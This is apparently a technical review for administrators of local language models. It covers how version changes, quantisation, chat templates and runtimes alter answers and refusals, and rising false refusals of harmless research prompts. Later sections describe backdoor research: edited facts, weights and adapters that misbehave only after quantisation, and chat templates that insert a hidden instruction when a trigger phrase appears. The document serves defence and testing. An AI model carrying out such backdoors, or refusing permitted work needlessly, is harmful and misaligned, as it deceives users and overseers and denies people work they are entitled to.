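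In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and concluded that refusals vary less between versions of a family than between families. On a set of statements about demographic groups, the refusal rate for harmless prompts rose only from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. On Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' offensiveness task, however, the rate for the same two models fell from 77% to 6%.

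The two results can both be true because the prompts were different. Al Hasan and Biswas also had too few versions of each family for the difference between families to be statistically significant. They compared overall refusal rates, but two versions can refuse different requests equally often. For an office that needs to discuss a sensitive employment case, the overall rate matters less than whether the model answers that kind of question.

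*RefusalBench* (2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's Opus on the same 141 prompts about biological research, with five attempts at each. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, no prompt changed from mostly answered to mostly refused, or the reverse. Version 4.7 refused 23 more prompts and answered none that the earlier version had refused. False refusals of harmless research prompts rose from 33% to 77%. Opus is a hosted model, but anyone could use the same method to compare two local model files prompt by prompt.

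Changes also appear to vary by publisher in models that accept images as well as text. In tests reported in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a newer Qwen model refused more often than its predecessor, while refusals fell slightly in Mistral's Pixtral models. An administrator can't assume that a newer version will be either stricter or more permissive.

### Output formats and tool calls

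Many applications pass a model's output straight to another program, so an extra sentence can cause a failure even if the answer is correct. Yu and colleagues found that early Llama versions often failed to give a valid score with the question-based prompt. They warn that this makes those versions' regression rates look too low, because a model with few usable answers has few correct ones to lose.

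Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried 25 programming prompts on seven hosted Claude models, with three to five attempts each. Functions for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but tasks that required JSON varied more. One model wrapped the requested data in an extra layer of metadata, another produced JavaScript instead of Python, and some added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. This was a small exploratory test in which the researchers used the public website and checked much of the output by hand. They also could not fix the exact model version, which is easier with a local file.

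Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of tool calls between successive versions of an open-weight model. The developer's test on two iPhones compared models of very different sizes. Qwen3.5's new tool-call format is a reason to expect failures with an old runtime, but not evidence of how often they occur.

### Training a new model to keep old answers

Publishers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on examples the old one classified correctly. Yan and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the new model's output moves away from the old model's, with extra weight on those examples. When they trained the same small network a second time, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the error rate stayed at about 30%.

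Combining the outputs of several networks cut the rate further, to 1.7%, but the combination had about 16 times as many weights. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with language models, imitation reduced flips by about a third. Combining models reduced them by 56% when the old and new models shared a design, but by only 21% when the new model was larger.

To reduce negative flips, Echterhoff and colleagues train a compatibility adapter for the new base model. It starts as a copy of the normal task adapter and is then trained further. This training keeps it close to the new model when it predicts the next token correctly and moves it towards the old one when it makes a mistake. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the method cut negative flips on the multiple-choice test from 10.3% to 6.1% of items and raised accuracy by almost seven points.

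The method helped less when the new model was much better. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, which more than doubled accuracy on the same test, the method reduced flips by only 5%. In the next update, to Phi 2, flips increased slightly. Imitating a weak model has little value. The researchers did not test updates that change the tokenizer.

More recent work deals with narrower cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) concerns classifiers that gain new categories. Its training method aims to preserve the margin by which the correct category outscores the others, since a small margin makes a flip more likely. Protecting the old categories this way can leave the model worse at the new ones.

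Chen and colleagues designed Heirloom to migrate adapters to a new model on a phone. The old model and its adapter first label examples stored on the phone. The phone then unloads that model and trains an adapter for the new one to give the same labels. The phone therefore does not have to hold both base models in memory at once or keep the user's original choices. In three larger updates, accuracy was within 1.7 points of ordinary retraining with those choices. One migration took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. Heirloom only works if the old weights are still available, which is another reason not to delete them straight after an update.

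### Sending some requests to the old model

An office that downloads finished model files usually can't retrain them, but it can keep the old model and use it for selected requests. Sheng and Lu tested a version of this in which the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk went to the old model. They report three examples:

| Update and task | Negative flips repaired | Change in accuracy |
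|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Only the last case brought a clear gain. Using the old model to repair a negative flip may also undo a positive one. The gain of 1.8 points was also small, about three of the 164 tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so an office that had to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

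The method is also demanding on local hardware. The signals in the table compare both models' probabilities, so both models have to process every request. A machine with enough memory for only one model would have to keep swapping them.

A simpler option is to divide the work by task. If tests show that the new model writes better letters but leaves out notice periods more often, the office can use it for letters and keep the old one for contracts. This requires no prediction about individual requests, but someone has to maintain both models and their prompts.

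### From benchmark results to a workplace

These flip rates can't be used to forecast the rate in a particular office. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5 in Sheng and Lu's tests, the loss of correct answers ranged from under 3% in school mathematics to 41.5% on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions. Summarising a contract differs from both tasks because the model is given the text, so it has less to recall, but it has to decide what to include. If the old model found almost every notice period because they were easy to find, the new one may too.

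Benchmarks also treat every item as equally important. In an office, 20 slightly clumsier letters may not matter, while one missed notice period could commit the firm to another year's rent. Benchmark questions usually have a single correct answer, whereas a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the clause the reader needed.

The installation also affects how a model performs, and benchmarks rarely use the office's system prompt, chat template, context size or adapter. The results for Qwen and Gemma show how much difference a prompt or persona can make. *Prompt Migration* (2025), an account of moving applications between hosted models, reports that even the format of the examples in a prompt, such as plain text, JSON or XML, mattered a lot. A new model may therefore do badly with the old prompt and well with a revised one, so a fair test should try both.

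An office can find out more by testing the model on its own tasks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends taking a fixed set of cases from the organisation's main tasks and past failures, and running it again whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes. The organisation checks the new answers for specific problems, such as new factual errors or leaks of sensitive information. The answers do not have to match the old ones word for word.

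Chishti and colleagues suggest setting requirements in advance and separately for each kind of risk, so that a better average cannot hide a serious failure. For the contract office, the requirements could include the correct notice period in every summary and valid JSON in every output. The administrator would run both models on the same old contracts, with the settings staff use, and read each case where the old model met a requirement and the new one did not. If the new model fails a requirement, the old file stays in use until someone finds a prompt or a model that passes.

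## Experiments comparing different files of the same model

An office can get different answers without moving to a new model version. Publishers offer the same model in several quantisations, correct its chat template after release and sometimes convert it again, usually under the same name. Even an unchanged file can give different answers in another runtime or on another graphics card.

### Quantisation can change answers but not scores

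In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantisation schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed, counting both those that went from right to wrong (negative flips) and those that went from wrong to right.

Rounding the weights corrects almost as many answers as it makes wrong. The researchers attribute this to the margin between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding is more likely to reverse the order of the two choices when the margin is narrow, so wrong answers change more often. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

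Suppose the original model had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The 4-bit version would get 30 of those wrong and give different answers to 53 of the questions the original got wrong. If half of those 53 new answers were correct, accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, although about 56 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

In theory, two files with equal scores could differ far more than this. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that two files with 60% accuracy may both be right on only 20% of the questions. Each file gets 40% wrong, so if they never fail on the same question, one or the other is wrong on 80%.

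In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) tested GGUF files, which Dutta and colleagues did not. The study used two common 4-bit formats. Q4_0 treats all the main weights alike, while Q4_K stores the more sensitive ones with more bits. The table shows results on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Flips again include changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

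| Model | Original accuracy | Q4_K accuracy | Q4_K flips | Q4_0 accuracy | Q4_0 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 77.1% | 2.7% | 77.2% | 4.1% |
| Teuken 7B | 68.9% | 69.2% | 3.4% | 68.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 77.6% | 3.3% | 76.9% | 4.1% |

For Llama, the Q4_K and Q4_0 files have nearly the same size and accuracy. The researchers also compared the probabilities that each file gave to every possible next token. To match the original's prediction, about 5% of the probability would have to move to other tokens for Q4_K, and about 22% for Q4_0. This measures how much a file's predictions differ from the original's, not how much worse its answers are. The models were base versions without chat training.

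Counting flips can also miss a change. Two smaller models in the study answered "true" to every question in a reading test, at every level of quantisation. Their accuracy therefore stayed at 62.2% and no answer flipped, even though quantisation had changed the weights.

For a chat model, Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured 13 llama.cpp formats of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Five of the files scored as follows:

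| File | Size reduction | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Common sense (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | – | 77.6 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| Q5_0 | 65% | 79.1 | 80.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Q4_K_M | 69% | 77.4 | 79.1 | 62.4 | 72.4 |
| Q3_K_M | 75% | 73.2 | 77.2 | 62.0 | 73.4 |
| Q3_K_S | 77% | 68.3 | 73.9 | 59.3 | 71.9 |

Replacing Q4_K_M with Q3_K_S saves about 1.2 gigabytes and lowers the score by nine points in mathematics, but by less than one point in common sense. An office that tried only a few common-sense questions would probably not notice the difference. Kurt warns that the small gains over the original, such as those of Q5_0, may be noise. The study gives no flip rates, so a number of Q4_K_M's mathematics answers may have changed even though its score fell only slightly.

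### Quantisation and refusals

Administrators usually check the quality of a quantised file's answers, which can be a poor guide to what it refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of six models and several formats. In nine of them, the file's refusal rate for harmful requests was at least ten percentage points lower than the original's, although the quality of its text stayed about the same or improved. The largest drops, of 62 and 68 points, were in two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

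Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, 4-bit methods common outside GGUF. The other two were GGUF files with two or three bits per weight. None of the six Q4_K_M files was in this group, and their refusal rates, as judged by another language model, changed by no more than 2.7 points. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after wider safety checks.

Files that had become less safe tended to produce refusals with more varied openings in place of stock phrases. Kadadekar used this change to build a quick screening test that flagged all the dangerous files, but tuned it on the same files it was tested on, so it may work less well on others.

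Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small models in MLX, a runtime for Apple's processors. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusals), while the 4-bit version complied with 34.8%. The 4-bit version's refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style was also 5.7 percentage points higher, so better recognition of harm does not fully explain the change.

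Qwen 2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction, but only in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. The original continued with harmful content 18.0% of the time, and the 4-bit version did so 24.2% of the time. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. When the rounding errors were shuffled among the weights, or replaced with random noise of equal size, the average change in refusals was close to zero. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs from one file to the next. Halving Llama's real rounding errors barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts still fell by 5.8 points, a change that a perplexity check would probably have missed.

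Kaya tested Q4_K_M files from llama.cpp for two models, Llama and Qwen 2.5. The overall rate did not change significantly for either model, but the verdict changed on 12% to 16% of individual prompts, in both directions. Even the 8-bit versions in MLX reproduced only 7% to 35% of the original replies word for word, with no significant change in overall rates. Different wording after a change of quantisation is therefore not enough to conclude that the file is worse. Kaya recommends using 8-bit files where memory allows and comparing each 4-bit file with its original.

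### How a wrong marker changes the input

Two files can also contain identical weights but different templates or tokenizer settings. Suppose somebody converts a model with a template meant for another one:

1. The application passes on a system message ("Always state the notice period") and a user's message containing the contract.
2. The template puts the other model's markers around them.
3. The tokenizer has a single number for each of its own markers, but may have none for these. It cuts them into ordinary pieces such as brackets and letters.
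4. The model receives a sequence unlike the conversations in its training. It may treat the instruction as part of the contract, or continue the user's message instead of answering.

A wrong stop token causes errors at the end of an answer. Suppose the model finishes with token 106, but the file lists token 1 as the stop token. The runtime doesn't stop at token 106, and the model may write the user's next question and then answer it, until it reaches the length limit. The application then adds all this text to the conversation, so the error can also affect later answers.

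Such faults can be obvious. Unsloth, a company that publishes many GGUF files, lists a wrong template as the most common cause of gibberish and endless output in models exported from its software. An extra or missing start token is another possible cause.

Changes in refusals are harder to notice. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent 520 harmful instructions to four open-weight models with their normal templates, with another model's template and with no template markers. Without markers, all four gave harmful answers much more often. When ChatML replaced the normal template, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 38% for Vicuna, stayed below 1% for Llama 3 and fell from 23% to 9% for Mistral.

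*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that removed parts of the template one at a time from models trained on a larger model's answers. The effect on harmful answers varied, and no single part seemed to explain it across the three model families.

### Corrected files under the same name

A fault in a few lines of the template of Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, greatly reduced the model's valid tool calls. In a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot AI's own service made nearly 1,300 valid tool calls, while the published model made only 218 when an engineer ran it in the runtime vLLM, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

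When the engineer built the prompts outside the server and sent them as finished text, most of the failures disappeared, so the weights were not the main problem. For security reasons, vLLM passed a setting to the template only if the tokenizer's code listed that setting by name. Kimi's code did not list the setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. vLLM dropped that setting without an error message, so the prompts ended after the user's message, without the marker.

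A second fault affected conversations that contained an empty message. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the code for that list into the prompt. Moonshot AI corrected its files on Hugging Face under the same model name. Valid tool calls rose to 1,007 according to the article's results table, or 971 according to its text. vLLM advises users to choose a version later than a particular commit. An administrator who had pinned an earlier version would have kept the faults.

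With GGUF, a publisher has to replace a large file to correct a few lines of template. In *Update chat template*, CISCai asked a volunteer to do this and offered a script that writes the new template into a copy of the file without repeating the quantisation. The volunteer eventually remade the files from scratch to include tokenizer fixes too, and published them in the same repository. In *Update chat templates*, CISCai made the same request to another volunteer, who no longer had the rented server that had made the files and would have had to download, edit and re-upload every quantisation. Some faulty files may therefore stay online.

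Publishers still make such corrections. The change log for a repository of Gemma 4 files shows that danielhanchen (2026) added Google's updated chat template on 18 July 2026. An office's llama.cpp server that checks the file's web address at each start would download a correction like this at the next restart.

Conversion and download tools can introduce differences too. In December 2025 a contributor, SmartestWashingMachine (2025), fixed a fault in llama.cpp's conversion script, which had assumed a standard template for some Mistral models instead of using the model's own. Two volunteers who converted the same weights, one before the fix and one after, could therefore have published files with different templates. A reply in the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* suggests that Hugging Face supplied a simplified template to users who fetched a model through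 Ollama, even though the GGUF file contained the full one.

### The same file in another runtime or on another machine

Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

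A model adds long lists of numbers to calculate each token's probability, and the order of the additions can slightly change the result. These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which the model chooses "eggs" with one order and "butter" with another. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may then differ completely. This can happen even at a temperature of 0.

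Different graphics cards divide the additions differently, and even a single card can divide them differently when it processes several requests together (batching). On a shared office server, the wording of a summary could therefore depend on how many colleagues are using the model at the time.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment with 12 combinations of graphics card type, number of cards and batch size. The weights stayed the same, and the model always chose the most likely token. Accuracy varied substantially between the combinations with BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps few significant digits. It varied less with FP16, which keeps more digits, and hardly at all with 32-bit numbers.

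Greater precision makes the model slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes fixing the order of the additions instead, so that different GPUs calculate the same way.

An office with one machine and one user may see none of this. When Kaya ran 100 prompts twice with the same weights and software, two models each gave identical answers both times. Changing the runtime also had little effect on the overall results. Between MLX and llama.cpp, the unquantised models' rates of harmful or compliant answers differed by 2.5 percentage points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, and neither difference was statistically significant.

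Changes to default settings can affect a model's output more than rounding its weights. If an office moves a model to a runtime with a smaller default context window, the model may no longer receive all of a long contract. Updating a runtime could have a similar effect if the update changes a default.

A matching digest shows that the model file is the same, but does not guarantee the same answers. To reproduce the answers, an administrator also has to record the graphics card, its driver and the number of requests the server handles at once. Some publishers provide reference results for checking an installation. For example, Moonshot AI's tests, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, list the expected score on each benchmark along with the temperature and other settings.

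### Finding the cause by changing one part at a time

Suppose the contract office updates both its runtime and its model file over a weekend. The model's name and quantisation have not changed, but on Monday some summaries lack the notice period. The administrator still has the old file and the old runtime, and chooses 40 old contracts to test with.

The first step is to find out how much the answers vary by themselves. The administrator sets the temperature to 0, sends one request at a time and runs the old installation twice. Both runs give the correct notice period for 38 contracts. The administrator then tries other combinations on the same machine, with the same system prompt, context size and sampling settings:

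| Model file | Runtime | Chat template | Correct notice periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 38 of 40 |
| New | New | New | 27 of 40 |
| Old | New | Old | 38 of 40 |
| New | Old | New | 27 of 40 |
| New | New | Old | 38 of 40 |

The third row rules out the new runtime as the cause, and the fourth shows that the new file causes the problem in the old runtime too. The file contains both weights and a template, so the administrator needs to check them separately. An ordinary digest covers the whole file, but llama.cpp has a tool that computes digests of the weights alone, so users can check the weights even after the metadata changes. Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) lists SHA-256 among its options. In this example, the digests of the weights match.

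The administrator then loads the new file with the old template, which llama.cpp allows, and the notice periods return. Comparing the templates shows that the new one omits the system message, so the model never received the instruction to state the notice period. The tool ggufdoctor can compare the template in a GGUF file with the one in the original model to show whether the publisher or the person who converted the file made the change.

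If the digests of the weights had differed, the administrator could have tried an 8-bit file of the same model to see whether quantisation had caused the problem. If the whole file had been identical and the old runtime had the same problem, the next step would have been to check the settings, the graphics card and the number of simultaneous requests. After finding the cause, the administrator should repeat the test with the office's usual sampling settings. Unsloth, for example, recommends Google's default temperature of 1.0 for Gemma 4. Answers vary from run to run at that temperature, so each contract would need several attempts.

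Sometimes a problem comes from how the model file and the runtime interact, and neither is faulty on its own. Kimi K2's missing marker resulted from how its tokenizer listed the settings and how vLLM filtered them, and changing either would have fixed it. If restoring the old file fixes a problem and restoring the old runtime also fixes it, the administrator should look for a conflict between the new versions.

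## Experiments with tampered model files

The template faults and rounding errors described so far were accidents. Researchers have also deliberately altered weights, adapters and chat templates to find out what a tampered file can do and whether the usual checks detect it.

### An edited fact under a borrowed name

In 2023 the company Mithril Security changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin report in *PoisonGPT* that the edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and otherwise answered as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it did not mention the altered fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company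 made the experiment public.

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on the benchmark ToxiGen, and accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is limited evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because ToxiGen is about hateful language and has no questions about the moon. It does show that a benchmark can only reveal a false answer if it includes a relevant question. Comparing the file's digest with one from the real EleutherAI repository would have exposed the edit, but someone who has misread the repository's name has no reason to do so.

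### Models that misbehave after conversion

Most users of local models run a quantised file that a volunteer made from the developer's weights. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this conversion without altering the conversion software. The attacker publishes a full-precision model that behaves well but misbehaves after an honest volunteer converts it to GGUF.

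They tested three models, nine GGUF formats with roughly two to six bits per weight, and three aims: insecure program code, a brand name in the answers, and refusals of ordinary requests. For each aim, one tampered original worked in all nine formats. The largest gaps between original and converted file came from Llama 3.1 8B:

| What they measured | Untouched original | Tampered original | Tampered model as Q4_K_M | Largest gap in any format |
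|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 100.0% | 36.1% | 88.7 points |
| Answers containing the brand name | 0.1% | 0.9% | 77.1% | 85.0 points |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 23.4% | 30.1 points |

At full precision, the tampered model wrote safer code than the untouched one, so a careful buyer who tested only those weights might have preferred it. A general benchmark on the converted file would also have done little to reveal the tampering, because the tampered Q4_K_M files scored between 64.7% and 65.5% on MMLU, close to the untouched original's 66.0%.

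The three aims differ in how easy they are to hide from users. Staff would notice within minutes if three quarters of the model's answers mentioned a hamburger chain. Insecure code could stay in use for months, because it runs normally and few people check it line by line.

In a further test, Egashira and colleagues tampered with four small chat models so that they would comply with harmful requests after conversion. The tampered models complied with at most 14.7% of the requests before conversion and with 75% to 94% after conversion to Q4_K_M.

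### Why testing the original does not certify the converted file

Quantisation rounds many different weights to the same value. In the Q4_0 example with a scale of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. A model has billions of weights rounded this way, so a vast number of different originals produce exactly the same quantised file. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that these originals can behave differently from one another. An attacker can therefore publish a harmless original that rounds to a harmful file. Tests of the original then do not cover the weights the office runs.

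The common GGUF formats choose their scales through a more complicated search than the one in this example, and earlier attacks could not handle it. Egashira and colleagues succeeded by using approximate limits on how far each weight could move, which preserved most of the rounding.

Dardini and colleagues applied the idea to translation models, using English military messages and their Ukrainian translations. At 16 bits, the tampered models made no measured errors in telling friend from enemy. After quantisation, they reversed the two in up to 85% of cases. A language model had generated the messages from templates, which may have made the swap easier to train than with real messages. How well the attack worked after quantisation depended on the quantisation scheme and the model, and could not be predicted from the number of bits alone.

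In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (January 2026), Song, Xu and colleagues reported higher success rates with INT8, FP4 and NF4, three formats that users often apply themselves when loading a model. Across four small models, the highest rates were 97.7% for compliance with harmful requests, 92.4% for inserted advertisements and 86.0% for needless refusals. They left open whether the method would work for GGUF.

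Their tampered models showed some signs of the tampering. The version of Llama 3.2 3B built to comply with harmful requests scored 45.0% at full precision on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, down from 51.5%. In the NF4 format it scored 34%, compared with 50% for the untouched model. An administrator who knew the untouched model's scores would have had a reason to investigate.

### A trusted model with a tampered adapter

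An attacker can tamper with only the adapter and leave the base model unchanged, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. Their adapters worked normally on the full-precision base model but made wrong decisions chosen by the attacker once someone quantised that model. One adapter passed unsafe content as safe, another labelled negative financial news as neutral, and a third called the wrong function.

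On the full-precision base model, the tampered adapters gave the attacker's answer to 7.3%, 1.3% and 0% of the targeted inputs, compared with 7.3%, 0% and 0% for harmless adapters for the same tasks. On bases quantised with the five methods used in training the attack, the tampered adapters' rates rose to between 48% and 100%. The attack also worked on GGUF's Q4_K_M, which was not used in the training, at rates of 44% for the financial adapter and 55% for the function-call adapter. With an 8-bit format, the rates fell to between 12% and 16%.

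Ordinary statistics of the tampered adapters' weights hardly differed from those of harmless ones, but comparing the adapters' answers did reveal the tampering. Li and colleagues put the same questions to each adapter on the full-precision base and on the quantised one, then counted the negative flips separately for each kind of correct answer. This audit rejected the tampered adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and harmless ones in at most 4%. It covered the five training methods but not GGUF, and the questions included the decisions under attack. If an attacker chose a rarer kind of input, the flips might stay below the audit's limit.

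An office that downloads only a finished GGUF file may have no full-precision version to compare it with, or no machine large enough to run one. It can still test the file on questions with known answers before using it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this test alone would have revealed many of the wrong decisions.

### Defences against quantisation attacks

One simple defence is to add a little random noise to the original weights before converting them. This moves some weights across a rounding limit and disturbs the attacker's arrangement. Egashira and colleagues found that this worked for GGUF, but that each model needed a different amount of noise. A standard deviation of 0.001 worked for Qwen 2.5 3B. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 made the model noticeably worse. They found these values by measuring the attack, which an administrator cannot do without knowing what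 the attack is.

Noise also gives little protection against a newer attack. *Widening the Gap*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes how a few extreme weights can be used to distort the rounding of the others. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested several defences against this attack. It succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 59% with noise, and 66% and 69% with two other recent defences, QVec and QuantGuard.

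Seo and colleagues' own defence uses 50 harmless prompts to compare the quantised model with the full-precision one. It gives each part of the quantised model and its full-precision counterpart the same input, measures how their outputs differ, and adds a correction to the quantised model. The full correction reduced the attack's success to 0.3%, and a smaller one reduced it to 7%. In a separate measurement on four models, the full correction raised average memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, while the smaller one raised it to 2.9.

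The correction requires no knowledge of the attack but needs the original weights, so it is a tool for whoever converts the model. The main experiments used INT8, NF4 and FP4. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the correction.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

Fogel and colleagues created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. They added fewer than ten lines to the chat template inside a GGUF file and left the weights unchanged, so no training was needed. The added lines check the user's latest message for a chosen phrase, the trigger. If the phrase is present, the template puts a hidden instruction before the rest of the model's input.

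The experiment covered 18 models of up to 72 billion weights, from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions: the clean or altered template, each with or without the trigger.

- With the clean template and no trigger, average accuracy was 90%.
- With only the altered template or only the trigger, accuracy moved by 1.7 points on average.
- With both, it fell to 15%.

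Individual models varied widely around the average. When triggered, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3 4B still answered 68% correctly. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. In a second experiment, triggered models added a web address chosen by the attacker to an average of 67% to 90% of their answers, depending on the disguise specified in the instruction.

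Three of the models gave similar results in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. This is expected, since all four runtimes apply the template before the model runs. Switching runtimes therefore gives no protection if the new one uses the same template.

Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the clean one. The contract office could run its 40 old contracts through such a file and find nothing wrong, unless one of the requests contained the trigger phrase. Attackers can choose a phrase that their victims use often and that testers are unlikely to try.

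Fogel and colleagues also uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, which scans uploads for malware, unsafe loading code and known vulnerabilities. The scans raised no warning, and the researchers then removed the files. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running local models, replied that users were responsible for reviewing the models they download.

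### Comparing the template with the publisher's

A template is readable text, so this kind of tampering is easier to find than a change in the weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it with the one in the original developer's repository. They released a small program that does this and shows every line that differs.

An exact match rules out an added backdoor in the template, provided the developer is honest and the reference comes from the developer. A mismatch is harder to interpret because volunteers correct faulty templates, developers revise them after release, and some organisations add their own instructions. Fogel and colleagues expect so many false alarms that the comparison would be impractical at scale.

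False alarms are a smaller problem for a single office, which may update its model a few times a year and can have someone read the few changed lines each time. The administrator can also avoid this review by having llama.cpp load the developer's own template instead of the one in the file. Neither step helps if the attacker has changed the weights.

A site with thousands of templates needs an automated check. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for templates that check the user's words for a particular phrase and then insert an instruction. Such a scan would have flagged the altered files in their evaluation. They acknowledge that an attacker who expects the scan could disguise the added lines, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than an exact match.

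### Malicious code and malicious behaviour

Hugging Face's scanners look mainly for malicious code, which attacks the computer. Some older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain commands, so loading one may run a program that steals passwords. Safetensors and GGUF store the weights as plain data, which prevents this kind of attack. Scanners can also recognise known malware and unsafe commands in the older files.

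Safer formats still depend on the program that reads them. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran chat templates without restrictions, so a template could execute commands on the user's machine. The package's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps them from reaching the rest of the system.

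A tampered model file can cause malicious behaviour without containing a forbidden command. The altered templates in Fogel and colleagues' experiments use only the ordinary functions that every template needs, so even a fully patched runtime runs them. Tampered weights are numbers, as all weights are. In both cases the computer works correctly and the harm comes from the output: a false answer that someone believes, insecure code that someone installs, or a tool call that another program carries out. A clean malware scan therefore gives an administrator good reason to think the file is safe to open, but it doesn't show that the model's answers can be trusted.

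### What backdoor detectors can find

Several groups have tried to find hidden triggers in a model without knowing them beforehand. Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack has the model generate text freely, since it may repeat fragments of the examples the attacker trained it on, and then searches these fragments for a likely trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, which includes the sizes many offices run. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models whose backdoor produced insecure code.

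Its success depends on the fragments appearing. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers tested this with a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, but it stood out when they compared the suspect model's internal response to it with a second model's.

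Other tampered models have no trigger phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models that gave biased answers whenever they were given a certain kind of task. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each one contained pieces of the biased content. Its median suspicion score was slightly lower for the poisoned models than for the clean ones. On a public model with an ordinary trigger, the same scanner ranked the correct phrase first.

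Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for backdoor triggers by reading a model's weights without running it. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million weights each. When Khilar trained models to hide the trigger's trace in the weights, the method no longer ranked the trigger first, although signs of it remained.

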